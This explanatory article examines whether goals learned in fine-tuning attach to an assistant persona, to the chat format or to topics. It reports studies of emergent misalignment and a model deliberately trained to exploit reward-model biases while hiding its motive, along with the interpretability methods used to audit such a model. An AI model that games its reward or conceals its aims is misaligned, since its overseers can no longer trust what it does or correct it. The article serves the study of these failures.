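# Does fine-tuning attach learned goals to the assistant persona or to topics?

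## What a trained goal can be attached to

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train the models behind ChatGPT and Claude further, so that they answer questions and carry out tasks as a helpful assistant would. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data, can leave the model with a goal or a bias, sometimes one that nobody intended. Because the data covers only some situations, it doesn't settle where else the goal will show up. The goal might become part of the character that the model plays in conversation. It might instead depend on the layout of the conversation or on the subjects that came up in training, or it might affect everything the network writes.

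If a bad goal belongs to the assistant persona, a test on almost any subject has some chance of exposing it. But a developer can miss a goal that depends on one subject, even after running thousands of tests on other subjects.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on several thousand conversations about cooking, and in each one the reply gives a recipe and praises chocolate. (The example is made up, but the chocolate comes from a real experiment in which researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the automatic scoring of its replies.) The model now praises chocolate in recipes. Because of how developers make assistants, it is not obvious what the praise depends on.

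### From base model to assistant

The first stage of training uses an enormous amount of text and produces a base model, which can only continue the text it receives. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, an article for general readers, gives the example of a base model given the question "What's the capital of France?" The model may well continue with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of such questions are common in its training data. If the prompt looks like a script, with "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it, the model will probably continue with an answer.

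Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe essentially every post-training episode as a dialogue between a user and "the Assistant", the character whose replies the model writes. The Assistant is distinct from the network, much as a character in a novel is distinct from the novelist. A persona is any character that a model can write as, with traits that hold across subjects. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mainly selects and refines one persona out of many.

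The script has a fixed layout, the chat template, which uses tags and line breaks to mark who is speaking. Every stage of post-training relies on it, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Even models built from the same base model can use different layouts. *Chat templates*, a Hugging Face guide for programmers, shows two models built from Mistral-7B. One encloses each user message in a pair of instruction markers, while the other puts a role tag, which names the speaker, before every message. The prompt normally ends with the Assistant's role tag, and the model writes on from there. Without that tag, according to the guide, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Some models depend heavily on their layout. OpenAI (2025) tells developers that its gpt-oss models will not work correctly outside the conversation format it trained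 them on.

In fine-tuning, the model predicts each token of a sample conversation from the tokens before it, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make the actual token more probable. Developers usually count only the Assistant's replies. In symbols, training then minimises

$$L = -\sum_{t \in A} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ stands for everything before it, and $A$ is the set of positions inside the Assistant's replies. The user's words still affect each prediction, as context, but the model gets no practice in writing them. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) both describe training of this kind, and one version of Mellum 2 counts only the last reply in a conversation. The restriction is a choice, though. In Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a common tool for fine-tuning, it is a setting that developers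 switch on.

The character, the role tag and the position of the reply nearly always occur together. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) links them especially closely. Its fine-tuning opens every Assistant turn with a special Assistant token, uses no system prompt, and teaches the persona entirely through the replies. The chocolate model's training has a similar overlap. Every time the model praised chocolate in training, it was writing as the Assistant, after the Assistant's tag, in the slot for a reply, and about food, so the data fit equally well with the goal being attached to any of these.

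### Features and steering

Some ways of telling the explanations apart use only what a model writes, while others examine the network's internal activity. At each token, that activity is a long list of numbers, and a feature is a direction in it that tends to represent one recognisable concept. In a well-known early example from 2024, Anthropic, which develops Claude, found that a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to mentions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Greek and other languages.

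Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that breaks the activity into features, few of which are active at once. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, set out the standard form. An encoder turns the activity $x$ into a longer list of feature strengths,

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

and a decoder rebuilds the activity from that list as $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}a + b_{\text{dec}}$. The function $\sigma$, together with a penalty during training, keeps most of the strengths at zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. On a recipe for brownies, an SAE might show a feature for chocolate, another for baking and another for lists of ingredients, with thousands more at zero.

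Steering means adding or subtracting a feature or direction while the model runs, to see what it causes. When Anthropic turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude's replies began to focus on the bridge. Directions can also be found without an SAE. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who feel a given emotion, averaged the model's activations over those stories, and subtracted the average for all emotions. They then had the model choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303.

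A feature can be active without causing what the model writes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives a simple example, in results its researchers call preliminary. When a prompt asks for the colour of grass, the model answers "Green", and two features related to green are active on the same token of the prompt. They look alike by the usual checks (which texts activate the feature most, and which words it makes more probable). Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other leaves the answer unchanged, because that feature mostly contributes to the numeric codes that programmers use for colours. When the prompt asks for the code for green instead, suppressing this second feature makes the model give the code for blue.

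Arad and colleagues found a similar split in Google's Gemma 2 models. Some features mainly detect patterns in the input, others mainly push the output toward certain words, and few do both. Their feature for the word "primary" is a detector. Steering with it had no useful effect at moderate strength, and at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over. Steering with a feature for "hair" produced coherent sentences about hair.

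An active chocolate feature in the fine-tuned model's replies would prove very little, because text about chocolate tends to activate it whatever the reason for the text. Suppressing a feature gives better evidence than turning it up, since turning it up shows only that the feature can produce the behaviour, not that it normally does. Suppression also needs a control, such as an equally large change to the activations in a random direction, because any large change may disturb the model.

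### Goals and habits

A model with a habit repeats a trained behaviour in situations like those in training, while a model with a goal produces new behaviours that serve the same end. If the chocolate model only adds an admiring sentence to its recipes, it has a habit. But it might also remove the vanilla and the good butter to leave money for chocolate when a user asks it to make a shopping list cheaper, or propose a savoury sauce with cocoa when a user mentions disliking sweet food. These behaviours would suggest a goal, because neither was in the training data and both serve the same end.

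Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The prompt gave the agent the goal of reaching a certain square in a text maze, so the experiment concerns goals in general rather than goals from fine-tuning. Mirroring or rotating the maze, or swapping start and finish, did not significantly change the agent's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went toward the key. The same agent can therefore pursue a goal and also show something that looks a lot like a habit, in nearly the same maze.

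*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) takes several hallmarks of goal-directed behaviour from psychology, including weighing the consequences of actions and ignoring distractions. It also argues that many measures fail to separate goal-directedness from ability. Similarly, if the chocolate model finds no clever new route to chocolate, it may lack the skill rather than the goal. Goals and habits can attach to the same things, and the same tests can be used to find what either is attached to.

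### Four attachments and four tests

The praise for chocolate could be attached to any of these:

- The persona: the Assistant has become a character who loves chocolate.
- The format: the praise depends on the chat template, through the role tag or the reply position, and it does not matter which character is replying.
- A topic or cue: recipes bring it out, or perhaps just a word such as "bake".
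- The network as a whole: whatever the model writes leans toward chocolate, whoever is speaking.

Four changes to the set-up should then have different effects. One can ask about something other than cooking, say a weekend in Brussels. One can remove the template and give the model the opening of a cookbook page as plain text. One can change the speaker, leaving the template in place but asking for a recipe in the voice of another character, a grumpy fishmonger perhaps. And one can suppress a feature that stands for the Assistant while the model answers an ordinary recipe question. If each attachment came in a pure form, the praise would behave like this:

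| Praise attached to | Change the topic | Remove the template | Change the speaker | Suppress the Assistant feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | stays | fades | fades | fades |
| Format | stays | fades | stays | stays |
| Topic or cue | fades | stays | stays | stays |
| Whole network | stays | stays | stays | stays |

A test on a new topic has to use one where chocolate could plausibly come up, because even a devoted chocolate lover would rarely mention it while fixing a spreadsheet. The goal can also be attached to both the persona and the topic. The Assistant may have become a character who cares about chocolate only when cooking, in which case the praise would fade if either the topic or the speaker changed. Praise that disappears outside recipes therefore doesn't rule out a role for the persona, so it is worth also testing recipes with a different speaker.

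Changing the speaker tests whether a goal is attached to the Assistant only if the rest of the format stays the same. If the model writes the user's next message instead of the Assistant's reply, the character, the tag and the position all change. Role-play keeps the tag and the position, but if the model plays a fishmonger, the Assistant may still be the one playing the part. Marks and colleagues discuss "unfaithful actors", personas that distort a role to serve their own goals. An Assistant that keeps recommending chocolate while playing a fishmonger could be one.

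Another variant is to rename the speakers. Sofroniew and colleagues recorded the directions for emotions in dialogues between a human and an AI, then did the same after replacing the two roles with generic names. The directions were highly similar. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one set for the current speaker and another for the other party, and none specific to the Assistant. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) keeps the words the same and changes only the role tag around them. This is a very narrow change in format, but the tag is also the model's main clue to who is speaking, so changing it may also change the persona.

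Suppression depends on picking the right feature. Some features appear only after post-training, and according to Marks and colleagues, some of these respond to particular chat-template tokens. Such a feature would be active throughout the Assistant's replies and could easily be mistaken for one that represents the persona. Suppressing it might remove praise that was attached to the chat format. One check is whether the feature is also active on Assistant-like characters in ordinary prose, which has no chat tags.

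A result in the bottom row of the table is also hard to interpret. If the praise turns up everywhere, the network itself may have acquired a preference, or traits of the Assistant may be spilling over into other text or other characters, which Marks and colleagues call "persona leakage".

### Why removing the template is not enough

Removing the chat template is the easiest of the four tests to run, but it cannot show whether a goal is attached to the persona or to the format, because it removes both. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" with no chat formatting. The model treated them as part of a file from a programming notebook and completed the file, rather than responding as the assistant, which would have written a poem. If the chocolate model stops praising chocolate without the template, the cause could be the loss of either the persona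 or the format.

The persona can also be absent when the template is present. When a user's whole message to Claude Opus 4.5 was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, a placeholder that programmers use, the model replied with Python code instead of speaking as the Assistant. A plain-text short story in which an AI assistant gives someone a recipe would be the opposite case, with the persona but not the template. The chocolate model's praise should appear in that story if it is attached to the persona, but not if it is attached to the template.

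In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) measured how removing the template affects a real behaviour, disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI". Maczan tested eight pairs of base and post-trained models with up to 9 billion parameters, using questions such as "What does it feel like to be you?" With the template, the post-trained models gave disclaimers in 53% of answers. Without it, they did so in 36%, and the base models did so in 12%.

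The drop from 53% to 36% is equally consistent with a disclaimer attached to the format and one attached to the persona. The gap between 36% and 12% could mean that post-training changed how the network writes in general. But the Assistant persona may also have been present without any tags, because a question about what it is like to be an AI may be enough to evoke it.

Maczan also steered three of the models without the template, adding a direction computed from answers with and without disclaimers. This brought disclaimers back to at least the rate seen with the template. In Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 52% to 75%, the same as with the template. A random direction of the same size had little effect on Gemma and Llama but lowered Qwen's disclaimer rate by 25 points, and Maczan has no confirmed explanation for that. The experiment shows that a model can produce disclaimers at the full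 rate without the template. It does not show that the persona is responsible, because the added direction represents disclaiming rather than the Assistant. Testing the persona's role would require keeping the template, suppressing a feature that represents the Assistant, and checking whether the disclaimers disappear.

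## Why training on narrow examples might change a whole character

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when a model they trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. The model gave misaligned answers only some of the time. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's team selected and 6% on a wider set of 48.

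Marks and colleagues explain the effect with the persona selection model. According to this theory, training the Assistant to give a particular reply to a prompt makes it more like the sort of character who would reply that way. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into code unasked is probably not a competent, ethical assistant and may well be malicious, and malicious people behave badly on other subjects too. The character need not be malicious. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as if the Assistant were living in the nineteenth century.

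Marks and colleagues credit the idea to Andreas (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus (2022), Hubinger and colleagues (2023), Shanahan and colleagues (2023), Byrnes (2024) and nostalgebraist (2025).

### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the argument a precise form. Suppose the network assigns a probability to each character $c$ that the Assistant might be. After a training example, the new probability is proportional to the old one times the chance that this character would have given the reply:

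$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(c)\, P(y \mid x, c)$$

The numbers here are invented. Before fine-tuning, the Assistant is ethical with probability 0.98, careless with probability 0.015 and malicious with probability 0.005. Their chances of writing insecure code unasked are 0.01, 0.3 and 0.9. Two examples are enough to reverse the picture (percentages rounded):

| Character | Before training | After one example | After two examples |
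|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 98% | 52% | 2% |
| Careless | 1.5% | 24% | 25% |
| Malicious | 0.5% | 24% | 74% |

The careless character is initially three times as likely as the malicious one, but only a third as likely to write the code. After one example, the two characters are equally likely, and each further example triples the odds in favor of the malicious one.

That result depends heavily on the 0.3. If careless programmers wrote this sort of code as often as malicious ones, more examples wouldn't help distinguish the two, and the probability of "malicious" would never rise above 25%. So the theory predicts emergent misalignment only if the code looks deliberate, and someone who already knows the outcome can choose numbers to fit it. A fairer test is to vary how deliberate the errors look and see whether misalignment changes accordingly.

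In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels from slightly wrong to nonsensical. None of the answers had harmful content. When the training answers were about mathematics, the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. We would expect this from the theory, since an honest person can easily make one slip in a sum but would hardly ever hand in nonsense.

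The researchers explain the misalignment without reference to a character, attributing it to a conflict inside the network, which gives the wrong answer in conversation but still assigns more probability to the right one in a multiple-choice test. In a second experiment, they taught the model single false facts about recent events in two ways. One set of training replies came from a model instructed to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false. The other set described a coherent world in which it was true. The researchers removed the instructions before fine-tuning. Training on the coherent world produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

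A change of character would explain that too, because the first set suggests a speaker who lies and the second suggests an honest speaker in a different world. If so, one might expect the two sets to score differently on the model's internal directions for traits such as dishonesty. But both scored higher than true statements did, by similar amounts, so the scores did not predict which set would do more harm.

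### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. In the worked example, the user would ask for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about security. Ethical, careless and malicious assistants are about equally likely to write it when asked, so training on it doesn't favour any of them, and the probability that the assistant is ethical stays at 98%. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

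The method works in several settings. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, with a line at the top of each prompt telling the model it was a malicious, evil assistant. When tested without that line, the model still wrote insecure code but showed far less emergent misalignment than a model trained on the same data without the line. A more specific line, about code that often contains a subtle error, also worked, but a very similar line that didn't mention the error failed.

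Training on replies that only expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, also caused some emergent misalignment, and the same evil-assistant line reduced this misalignment. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network picks up malign intent from the replies even though a human reader would find none, and that the line explains the intent away.

They also offer a more general explanation that doesn't involve character. Fine-tuning changes a network more when the training text is improbable, and the added line makes the reply less surprising, so the network changes less. This would also explain their simplest experiment, where every training reply was in Spanish and in capital letters. With "You always speak in Spanish." in the training prompts, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English. Speaking Spanish has little to do with good or bad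 character, so the success of inoculation is weaker evidence for the persona account than the school-play comparison suggests.

Nadaf looked for the effect of intent at the first step of training the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Two datasets contained identical insecure code, but one presented it as educational. The first step on the plain version pushed the model further toward misaligned answers than the first step on the educational version did, and the difference was about 7% of the push that both versions shared. After 375 steps, the difference in behaviour had disappeared or even reversed. Models trained on the plain version gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. Inoculation has other measured failures, including misbehaviour that returns when a later prompt resembles the training prompts.

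### Malicious, or malicious only when coding?

The worked example left out a character who writes insecure code whenever possible but is decent about everything else. We can give this fourth hypothesis, "malicious only when coding", a prior of 0.0005, a tenth of the prior for "malicious". Both characters have a 0.9 chance of writing insecure code. Each example multiplies both probabilities by 0.9, so training on code alone can't change the ratio between them, which is 10 to 1 after two examples and after 6,000.

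As with the chocolate recipes, the data don't determine whether the behaviour is attached to the persona or to a topic. If the model becomes broadly malicious, something other than the insecure code must have determined that outcome.

Ordinary conversations in the training mix could instead favour an assistant that is malicious only when coding. Suppose this assistant gives normal, helpful answers to ordinary questions 99% of the time, while a generally malicious one does so 80% of the time. Each ordinary conversation then favours the first by a factor of about 1.24, and the eleventh makes it the more likely of the two. The model would end up malicious only when coding. But if the generally malicious assistant hides its malice and also answers ordinary questions normally 99% of the time, these conversations don't distinguish the two either.

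Without such data, the outcome depends on which solution the network is disposed to find, and neural networks tend to prefer simple ones. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat this preference as a form of data compression. In their idealised account, a network learns the rule $p$ that minimises

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of bits per example lost to imperfect predictions. A more complicated rule wins only when there is enough data to repay its longer description. On code alone, the two malicious characters have the same $D$, so the shorter description wins at any $N$. In the invented numbers, the 10-to-1 prior is worth 3.3 bits and each ordinary conversation pays back 0.31, which again gives eleven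 conversations.

Marty and colleagues tested the account on networks that judged whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. The digit's colour was an easier but less reliable clue than its shape. As the theory predicted, the networks switched from colour to shape as the training data grew. It is much less clear whether this carries over to language models, because the length of a description depends on what the learner has already learned. A model trained on thousands of novels can presumably describe a villain very briefly. Those novels also include many characters who are crooked at work but kind at home, so the narrower character may need only a slightly longer description.

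Some direct evidence suggests that the narrow solution is hard to reach. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), researchers varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task and found no solution that fitted the training data equally well and was significantly better aligned. A failed search on one task doesn't show that no such solution exists.

Training on bad behaviour in several subjects should also rule out a character who misbehaves only when coding. Nadaf kept the total amount of bad data fixed and spread it over code, medicine, finance and sport. This made misaligned answers to unrelated questions more probable than adding together the weight changes from four separately trained models did. But aligned answers also became more probable, and the effect changed sign after subtracting that rise. When the models generated replies, those trained on four subjects were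 misaligned 26.9% of the time and those trained on one subject 15.4% on average, a difference that could easily be chance. If training used evidence about a character at all efficiently, the result should be clearer.

### Learning about a character from documents

If the persona account is right, a model should be able to learn how the Assistant behaves from descriptions of the Assistant as well as from examples of its behaviour, since both are evidence about its character.

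In an early test, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. The training data contained no example of Pangolin speaking. They then asked the model to reply as each chatbot. With 300 copies of a single description per chatbot, it behaved as described at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, a difference the researchers attributed to noise. With 300 paraphrases instead, the average rose to 17%. Models recalled descriptions more easily than they acted on them.

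A further experiment rewarded a smaller model, LLaMA-7B, for using information from its training documents. The prompt asked for a film review, and the reward was much larger if the reply was in German, which the prompt didn't mention. After 500 training steps, models trained on documents about Pangolin replied in German 88% of the time. Control models, trained on documents that didn't mention Pangolin, never found the larger reward. Afterwards, the Pangolin-trained models tended to use German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. They had found the behaviour through one character, but after training on reward it was no longer limited to that character.

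Marks and colleagues describe a newer result from Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained Llama Nemotron on documents about itself. In these documents, the model adds type hints (notes on what kind of value each variable holds) to Python code only when it is being evaluated. After training, it added them when it was told in the prompt that it was being evaluated, or when it could infer this. Documents can therefore state a condition outright, such as "only during evaluations" or "only when coding", that no set of one-sided examples could establish.

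In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful documents written by humans didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on instructions and replies generated from the same content did. The persona account explains this difference by treating a harmful reply as evidence about the Assistant's character and a harmful document as evidence about its writer. But the documents also lacked the conversational format, so the same result would follow if the behaviour were attached to that format.

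### Is the character really what changes?

Marks and colleagues give three reasons why a network would adjust a character instead of learning something new. First, a base model can already imitate people with many different goals and circumstances, so it has a general-purpose way of producing goal-directed behaviour. Second, post-training only trains the model to produce conversations that some human-like character could plausibly have. Third, training tends to adapt what is already there, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers.

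These reasons make reuse likely, but they don't show that fine-tuning is Bayesian updating. Marks and colleagues judge that view somewhat too strong, partly because post-trained models contain some features that their base models lack. Bayesian updating also gives the wrong predictions over a full dataset. Suppose an ethical assistant writes insecure code on request 80% of the time, because it sometimes refuses, and a malicious one does so 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, "malicious" would overtake "ethical" after 31 examples, and inoculation would fail long before the 6,000th. Fine-tuning is evidently a much cruder process, and its effect depends on settings that Bayes' rule doesn't include, such as the learning rate.

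Harmful fine-tuning also seems to damage a model's general ability to play characters. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 19% of the time before fine-tuning and 73% of the time after training on insecure code. Training on secure code raised the figure to 48%, so part of the change comes from fine-tuning of any kind.

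These results don't look much like training has selected a villain, either. When the original models played toxic characters, they gave low ratings to care and fairness. The models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, mostly kept those ratings high. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points to a related gap in the theory, which doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be.

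Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, go further and argue that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. They measured how close each test question was to the centre of the training data in the original model's internal activity. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. This counts against the idea of a new character who is equally bad on every subject. The persona theory fits the result better if the character is worse on some subjects than others, but then something else has to explain which subjects those are.

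The most direct evidence for the theory is that features inside the network that respond to certain kinds of character in ordinary text also affect the Assistant's behaviour. Marks and colleagues caution that features inherited from the base model may be easier to interpret than those learned in post-training. If so, researchers would keep finding inherited features because those are the ones their tools can find.

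In Nadaf's main experiment, the model processed identical replies twice, with the speaker described first as reckless and then as cautious, and Nadaf recorded the differences in internal activity as directions. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the speaker directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This suggests that directions representing who is speaking can produce broad misalignment. But with them removed, the model didn't learn to give the harmful advice either, and the random directions may carry far less of the network's normal activity. The intervention may have stopped the model from portraying any bad character, on any subject, rather than letting it learn the harmful advice without becoming broadly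 misaligned.

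## A hidden goal represented in every assistant conversation

The chocolate in the earlier examples comes from a model that learned dozens of odd behaviours, all of them supposed ways to earn a high score from a reward model. A reward model scores replies during training, and developers use the scores to make high-scoring replies more likely. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examined this model, a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found a feature that represents flaws in reward models. The feature was active in every chat conversation they tried, even those unrelated to reward models. The paper concluded that the goal of exploiting these flaws had become part of the Assistant character.

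The results make it unlikely that the goal was attached to particular topics, but they are much weaker evidence that it was attached to the character rather than to the chat format.

### How the model learned the goal

Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others built a model with a secret goal for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which four teams of people investigated it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, and their *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025) describes how the original training worked.

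In the first stage, the model read invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, called RM biases. The documents presented these biases as findings from a fictional University of Oxford study. For example, reward models supposedly prefer recipes with chocolate, numbers with unnecessary decimal places, and replies that recommend a film. The documents were ordinary text with no chat format.

In the second stage, the model learned to act on the biases as the Assistant. The team fine-tuned it on sample replies and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some of its own replies and penalises others. The model got no training in acting on five of the biases, though it had read about them. The training also penalised any mention of the biases, so the model did not reveal its motives when asked.

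Over the second stage, the model acted increasingly often on the biases it was practising, the five held-out biases, and new biases that the researchers described in the prompt. If it had learned only a set of habits, it would have acted only on the biases it practised. Lindsey and colleagues infer that the model had learned a general strategy of pleasing reward models.

Another possible explanation for the held-out biases is that the model picked them up just from reading about them, as GPT-3 did to some extent with Pangolin, the fictitious chatbot that answers in German. If the documents suggest that language models generally behave in these ways, the Assistant might do so because it is a language model, whether or not this earns a high score. The new biases are better evidence of a goal, because no document had described them and the model still acted on them when they appeared in the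 prompt.

### A stand-in for the network

A model like Claude 3.5 Haiku is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token separately. Both parts add their results to each token's residual stream, a list of numbers that later layers read.

A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one point in this process. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also breaks activity into features, but it uses them to imitate what the MLPs do. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the definition. At layer $\ell$, the transcoder reads the residual stream $x^{\ell}$ and computes a list of feature strengths,

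$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. It then predicts the output of the MLP at that layer by adding up contributions from the features at that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimises the squared error between the predictions $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the real MLP outputs $y^{\ell}$, $\sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2$, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. Because a feature can contribute to every later layer, the explanations are much simpler than they would be if each layer had a separate set of features.

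The transcoder for the hidden-goal model has 10 million features. Lindsey and colleagues trained it only on pretraining text, which for this model includes the invented documents. They used no chat conversations, so the transcoder's training data excluded the replies used to train the model to act on the biases.

To study a single prompt, the researchers put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. They copy the attention patterns from the original model's run on that prompt, and they add a correction wherever the transcoder's prediction is off, so that the stand-in gives exactly the same output as the original. With everything else fixed, the features affect one another by simple addition. A feature $s$ with strength $a_s$ contributes

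$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

to a later feature $t$, where $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection between them, and the input to $t$ is the sum of these contributions. An attribution graph is a diagram of them, running from the words of the prompt to the next word of the reply. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. This typically removes nine-tenths of the features and other nodes at the cost of a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains. They then group features with similar meanings by hand.

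In one of the simpler examples, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. The graph also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

A graph like this describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers tested it by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

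### Active in 100 conversations out of 100

In pretraining text, the most important feature in the hidden-goal model is active almost exclusively where the text mentions the fictional Oxford study or the biases in it. Lindsey and colleagues then tried 100 short questions and statements in chat format, with "Human:" before each one and "Assistant:" after it, and the feature was active in all 100. When they presented the same 100 as plain text, it was active in only one, "Write a poem about a rainy day in Paris", and one of the biases concerns poems.

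They found five more features that seemed related to the biases, but the texts that activate these features most strongly were harder to interpret.

| Feature | Active in chat format | Active in plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Main RM bias feature | 100% | 1% |
| Related feature 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Related feature 2 | 19% | 1% |
| Related feature 3 | 68% | 0% |
| Related feature 4 | 92% | 0% |
| Related feature 5 | 100% | 3% |

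All six features are much more common in chat format, but only three were active in all 100 prompts. The feature at 19% must also depend on something else, perhaps the subject of the question. For the three that were always active, the true rate could still be as low as about 97%, and that estimate applies only to prompts like these. The test did not cover long conversations, for instance.

The prompts ended with the Assistant's tag, so the main feature was active before the model began its reply and couldn't have been triggered by bias in that reply. In the attribution graphs, the RM bias features get most of their input from features for Human/Assistant dialogue and for AI, which explains how they can be active whatever the subject of the conversation.

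### From the goal to the behaviour

A feature may be active without affecting what the model writes, like the second green feature in the grass example. Lindsey and colleagues therefore traced how the RM bias features influenced three replies.

In the first, a user asks for a one-line poem. The model writes a rhyme about roses and violets, and then adds another rhyme about the pleasure of writing the first. This extra verse is one of the five held-out biases, and the model adds it about 85% of the time. The graph for the word "And", which begins the extra verse, has three main steps:

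1. Features for Human/Assistant dialogue and for AI activate the RM bias features.
2. The RM bias features and a group of poetry features together activate several groups of features for adding something to a text that seems finished.
3. Two of these groups make "And now" more probable as the next words.

Suppressing the RM bias features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to about 12%. (The starting figure is lower than 85%, presumably because it applies to one point in one transcript.) So the features cause most of this behaviour. The remaining 12% might come from other routes, or from parts of the goal that the transcoder missed.

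In the second, a user asks about top law schools. The model lists five and then reminds the user to call 9-1-1 if they witness a crime. Adding this advice to anything about law is another held-out bias. The researchers sampled 50 continuations from the end of the list. The model gave the 9-1-1 advice in 42% of them, encouraged the user to vote in 56%, and did neither in one. Encouraging users to vote is a trained bias meant for discussions of politics.

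The mechanism is similar to the one for the poem. Together, the RM bias features and a group of law features activate features for phrases such as "remember" and "by the way", for reporting emergencies to the authorities, and for voting. After suppression, 6% of the endings mentioned 9-1-1 and none mentioned voting.

In both cases, the goal features are active from the start and the topic determines what they lead to. With poetry features they lead to an extra verse, and with law features to advice about crime. Both behaviors depend on the same goal features, although someone who looked only at the replies might conclude that they were two unrelated quirks, each attached to its own topic.

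### Two routes to chocolate

In the third reply, the model answers "Chocolate" when a user asks it to name the best ingredient to put in a soup in one word. Training had included this behaviour, but not the extra verse or the 9-1-1 advice.

The RM bias features contribute only weakly to the answer, both directly and through features for baking ingredients. In the graph, features that are active in recipes without any chocolate, such as features for herbs, contribute more. These connect directly to the word "chocolate" without passing through the goal features. Lindsey and colleagues think that fine-tuning gave the model a "hardwired" bias towards chocolate in any recipe, as well as strengthening the general circuit for pleasing reward models.

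This makes sense because training directly rewarded chocolate in recipes, and a connection from cooking to chocolate is enough to earn that reward. No such connection could have formed for the extra verse, since the model never practiced writing it.

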